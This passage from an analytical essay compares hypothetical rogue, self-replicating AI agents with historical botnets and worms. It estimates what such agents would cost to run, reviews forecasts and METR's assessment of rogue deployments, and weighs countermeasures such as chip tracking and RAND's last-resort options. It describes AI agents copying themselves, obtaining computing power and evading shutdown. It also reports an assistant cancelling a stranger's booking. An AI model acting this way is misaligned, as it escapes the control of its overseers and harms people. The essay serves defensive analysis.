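Techdirt objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The word also doesn't fit these agents under the definition used here, because they were still running on behalf of companies that could switch them off. Nor does it fit an Australian man's AI assistant, described by Axios, that cancelled a stranger's reservation when asked to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class.

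Reports like these would miss an agent that nobody noticed, and *Personality self-replicators* points out that a harmless agent looks much like any other web application. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an organisation could lose control of agents that have become able to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The organisation believes it has shut them down, but some copies keep running without its supervision, and outsiders can still trace their actions to it. Such agents would be the closest AI equivalent of the ownerless software in this record.

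### Hardware and monthly bills

Conficker needed only a Windows PC, whereas a large language model needs specialised chips with enough memory to hold its weights. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top freely downloadable models at around one terabyte. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few.

A terabyte would fill the memory of about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, the amount in Nvidia's widely used H100. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the 13 chips would cost $26 an hour, or about $19,000 a month. The earlier estimate of $1 an hour for an agent that never stops is much lower because an AI company spreads the cost of its chips over many customers. A group of agents could also split the cost, and 26 of them sharing one set of chips would pay $1 an hour each. A lone agent would pay far less to buy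 access from a company than to rent its own chips, but the company can refuse to serve it.

*Personality self-replicators* is about agents that buy access to a language model. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, turns a language model into an agent that can act over long periods. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Copying an agent means copying those files, while the model stays with the company that runs it.

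| | Worm such as Conficker | Agent using a company's model | Agent running its own large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it copies | A small program | About 50 kilobytes of text | About 1 terabyte |
| Upload time on a slow home connection (10 megabits a second) | Seconds | Under a second | Nine days |
| Hardware it needs | Any vulnerable PC | Any small server | About 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each |
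| Monthly cost of running nonstop | Nothing | About $730 | About $19,000 |
| Who can refuse it service | Nobody | The model company and the server company | The company renting out the chips |

The $114,072 held by the first Spore.fun agent would last 13 years at the costs in the middle column and six months at those in the last column.

The last column describes the largest open models. Smaller ones need less hardware, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that they are improving quickly. An agent could also avoid the bill by running on hijacked machines, as the experimental worm built by Guan and colleagues did, but those machines would need powerful chips. The old factory PCs and home routers where Conficker and Mozi survive could not run a large model, and the owner of an expensive AI server is more likely to notice someone else using it.

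Companies that refuse service have not stopped human criminals. When the host AS Troyak went offline in 2010, the Zeus control servers had another provider in less than a day. But those were ordinary servers, available from thousands of companies. Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres contain the vast majority of AI computing power, which means far fewer companies would have to cooperate to cut off a rogue AI agent. That advantage may shrink, because smuggling and legitimate sales are both spreading chips more widely.

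### How the forecasts answer one another

In November 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a threat model of rogue replication by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) cites it among scenarios in which an AI copies itself over the internet to computers around the world and coordinates the copies. Barnett, also drawing on METR's 2024 work, lists the abilities involved: obtaining computing power, copying the model's weights to new servers, and adapting to attempts at shutdown.

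*Rogue Replication Timeline* explores the idea in a story that branches off from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. Somebody releases a sufficiently capable open model in mid-2026. People then launch copies of it, some carelessly and some on purpose with starting money, and about 100,000 are running by November. Of these, 70 percent try to earn money, 20 percent carry out cyberwarfare for governments, 7 percent have miscellaneous goals, and 3 percent have destructive ones. The total reaches about a million by April 2027.

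The story's starting date, mid-2026, has passed, and nothing close to this seems to have happened. It is hard to believe that a population of that size went unnoticed, since more than a fifth of it would have been attacking things. A freely downloadable model that could copy itself in tests existed by May, so the story's failure to come true is some evidence against its mechanism as well as its date.

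The required growth rate was always high. If people had launched 1,000 agents at the start of July, the number would have had to double about every three weeks. Spore.fun's first agent had helpful developers and a booming market, and it produced 13 descendants in under five months, none of which lasted. At $1 an hour each, 100,000 agents would cost nearly $900 million a year. Rohlf cites estimates that North Korea stole $600 million to $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, so the agents would have needed to bring in about as much as one of the world's most successful groups of thieves just to pay for their computing.

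Rohlf concluded in October 2024 that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. Part of the case, that models could not yet do things such as find and exploit flaws in other people's systems, is out of date. The rest concerns the internet, where worms that infected a large share of it within hours were common until the 2010s and then became rare. Companies now patch faster and detect attacks sooner, the machines online are more varied, and a good software flaw is worth more to a spy who uses it secretly than to the author of a conspicuous worm. Those conditions would hamper an AI worm too, although the value of flaws to spies would be less of an obstacle if an AI could find new ones cheaply.

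Rohlf's figures on money, though, support the opposing view. A single reward for reporting a serious software flaw can reach tens of thousands of dollars, and $20,000 would cover an agent's $730 monthly bill for more than two years. The agents with public accounts earned almost nothing, but they were cheap programs doing simple jobs. An agent as good as a skilled security researcher could probably cover its own costs if the companies offering rewards agreed to pay it.

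*Personality self-replicators* answers the hardware objection by having the agent copy itself without the model, but the agent then depends on a model provider that can cut it off. The post replies that an agent can change providers, and that open models will eventually be good enough. Barnett, whose employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to halt AI development, supports the second point. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it or verify that every copy is gone. But a downloaded model can't run until somebody supplies the chips, which cost money every month.

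The post's most distinctive argument is that rogue agents could evolve. Agents that spread well would leave more copies, the copies would vary, and over time the population would get better at spreading. Once this had begun, the population might become difficult or impossible to remove. The mechanism is sound, but it needs many generations, and a population that can't pay its bills dies out before it can evolve much. The post rates the danger well below that of an AI that escapes with its own weights. It compares these agents to computer viruses, which waste people's time and money and damage trust but don't threaten civilisation.

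METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is narrower than the organisation's 2024 threat model. It assesses whether agents inside the companies that build them could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies monitored them. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

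This is the best-informed of the assessments, but the companies had some influence over it. They could withdraw without an announcement and could redact unpublished information about themselves, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important. The findings also predate that summer's incidents.

People could release a self-replicating agent deliberately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes worms released this way from agents that act on their own initiative, which it says face additional barriers. Deliberate release therefore seems likely to come first. It would also be more like the older cases, because the worm would have a human author whom police could arrest and who might abandon it, as Conficker's did.

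### Would defenders try harder?

Defenders have mostly worked hardest against the software that did the most damage. Police in several countries cooperated against GameOver Zeus, which had cost its victims more than $100 million, but some internet providers neglected Conficker once it had no working command channel.

An agent that stole large sums would probably get the second kind of response. *Rogue Replication Timeline* makes the same assumption. In its story, governments and AI companies go after the most damaging agents first, which is partly why few agents have destructive goals. Agents that only earn money are more common and survive longer.

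Fewer people would have to act to stop a rogue AI agent than to clean up Conficker, which depended on the owners of millions of PCs. A company that rents out servers can stop an agent by closing one account, without the customer's agreement, but it would lose the customer's payments. In the same scenario, one cloud provider or its employee recognises a valuable AI among the customers and sells copies of it instead of reporting it.

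The greater risk may come after companies close the accounts they know about and the damage stops. The agent's remaining copies would then look like Conficker in 2010, a nuisance that nobody is paid to remove. Leaving them running would be a worse mistake than it was with Conficker, because an agent could switch to a better model, unlike the worm, which hasn't changed since 2009.

AI companies have so far had strong reasons to respond to their own incidents. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was "consciously slowing down research". Stan reports that US lawmakers are pushing for kill switches. Neither a slowdown nor a kill switch would help much with an agent running on somebody else's computers.

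### Proposed responses and their costs

Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined three last resorts against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. Each had to work globally and be something the United States could carry out alone at short notice.

The most extreme option against rogue AI agents is to explode nuclear weapons in space, whose electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics below. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then the result is uncertain, because a metal-clad building without windows can weaken the pulse tenfold and data centres may be well shielded. The explosions would probably wreck power grids that people depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and retaliate.

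Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's copying and coordination. The most practical target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records for about a day, and a capable AI could manage without names. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables. All of these measures would badly disrupt banking, public safety and other essential services.

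A shutdown would also leave the AI on every machine it had reached, and the history of worms suggests that this is a serious drawback. Conficker and WannaCry have survived best on isolated networks, where sinkholes and removal commands cannot reach them. Disconnecting the world's computers would create many more isolated networks and deprive defenders of the tools that have worked.

The third option is to send other software after the AI. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the AI needs. Another would hunt for the AI and delete it. Vermeer considers both more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. The hunter might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer treats an off switch for the vermin as optional, because the rogue AI might find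 and use it. Without one, the vermin could keep running with no one in control, like Conficker.

Vermeer concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to be reliable and that prevention matters most, but this applies only to the worst case. Vermeer sets aside local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but says they would probably be better where defenders can identify the targets. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a separate essay by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, rejects the view that a superintelligent AI would be all but omnipotent, because computation and physics would still limit it.

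A much milder measure is for companies that rent out computers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Honest customers would all bear some expense and lose some privacy, and providers would lose sales. Identity checks have already hindered the models in the AI Security Institute's tests. *Rogue Replication Timeline* predicts that many agents will get past such checks with human help. The police could still look for the people who helped them.

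*Personality self-replicators* recommends that server companies, model providers and financial services each work out in advance how to recognise such agents and when to block them. This is difficult because many agents will be doing legitimate work for a responsible owner, and a crude filter would block them too.

Barnett would go further and have governments require new AI chips to report their location in order to work. Governments would also discourage direct sales of chips to small buyers, who could rent computing from large data centres instead. Barnett considers the costs relatively small if governments act now. These costs would fall mainly on buyers who want to own their hardware. The tracking would not cover chips already sold.

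Emergency planning is probably the cheapest proposal. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. They asked for faster ways to identify an attacker, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made beforehand. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but some of that pessimism came from the exercise's design, because the agents had already spread widely when the scenario began.

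Operation Endgame and the Sality takedown suggest that responses to rogue AI agents should be planned in advance. Police and companies prepared both operations beforehand and acted in several countries at once. If an agent spread within days, there would be no time to build such a partnership from nothing.

### Using the cases as base rates

These cases can inform separate parts of the rogue AI agent problem, but no single figure from them can serve as an agent's expected lifetime.

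| Question about an AI agent | Most relevant cases | Starting estimate | Main reason it may not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long would abandoned copies last on stolen machines? | Nugache, Kelihos, Conficker, Mozi | About a year and a half, or many years if they keep spreading | Large models need hardware that owners watch more closely |
| How soon would it return if defenders seized only its servers? | AS Troyak, Glupteba | Between a day and six months | Free human operators did the rebuilding |
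| Would cutting its copies off from one another work? | Sality, GameOver Zeus, Kelihos | Usually, for the existing copies | An agent may not need orders, and could change how it communicates |
| How long would it last on its own money? | Spore.fun, build or die | A few months | More capable agents may earn far more |
| Could a government stop a blockchain program it relied on? | Tornado Cash, Forsage | No, but it could drive away most human users | Agents may not be deterred as people are |
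| Would a blockchain's users take back money it had stolen? | The DAO, Parity | Rarely, and only if many of them had lost money | Two cases, both on Ethereum |
| Could police seize its money? | Lost bitcoin wallets, the LuBian coins | Only if they can get the key | The issuers of some currencies can freeze them |

The most useful fact about a particular agent is who pays for its computers. If it rents them, its bank balance and income are a better guide to how long it will last than any botnet, and Conficker's 17 years are irrelevant. If it runs on stolen machines, the botnets are relevant, but its expected life is shorter if it needs scarce chips. If it depends on an AI company's model, the closest evidence is OpenAI's two and a half hours, which is one case and involved the company's own system. An agent that changed arrangements would need a new estimate each time.

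An agent that a human deliberately releases and continues to sponsor resembles Sality or Glupteba, and could last as long as the sponsor stays free, interested and able to pay. Sality's operator kept that botnet running for 23 years.

These cases don't show how long an agent would last if it could plan, rewrite itself and respond to defenders without a human operator. Conficker and the other ownerless programs could not adapt, and the botnets that did adapt had human operators. The cases also don't show whether a population of such agents would grow, because Spore.fun's agents were few and depended on their developers' help. Forecasts on both questions have to rest on tests of what agents can do and on arguments about how defenders would respond.
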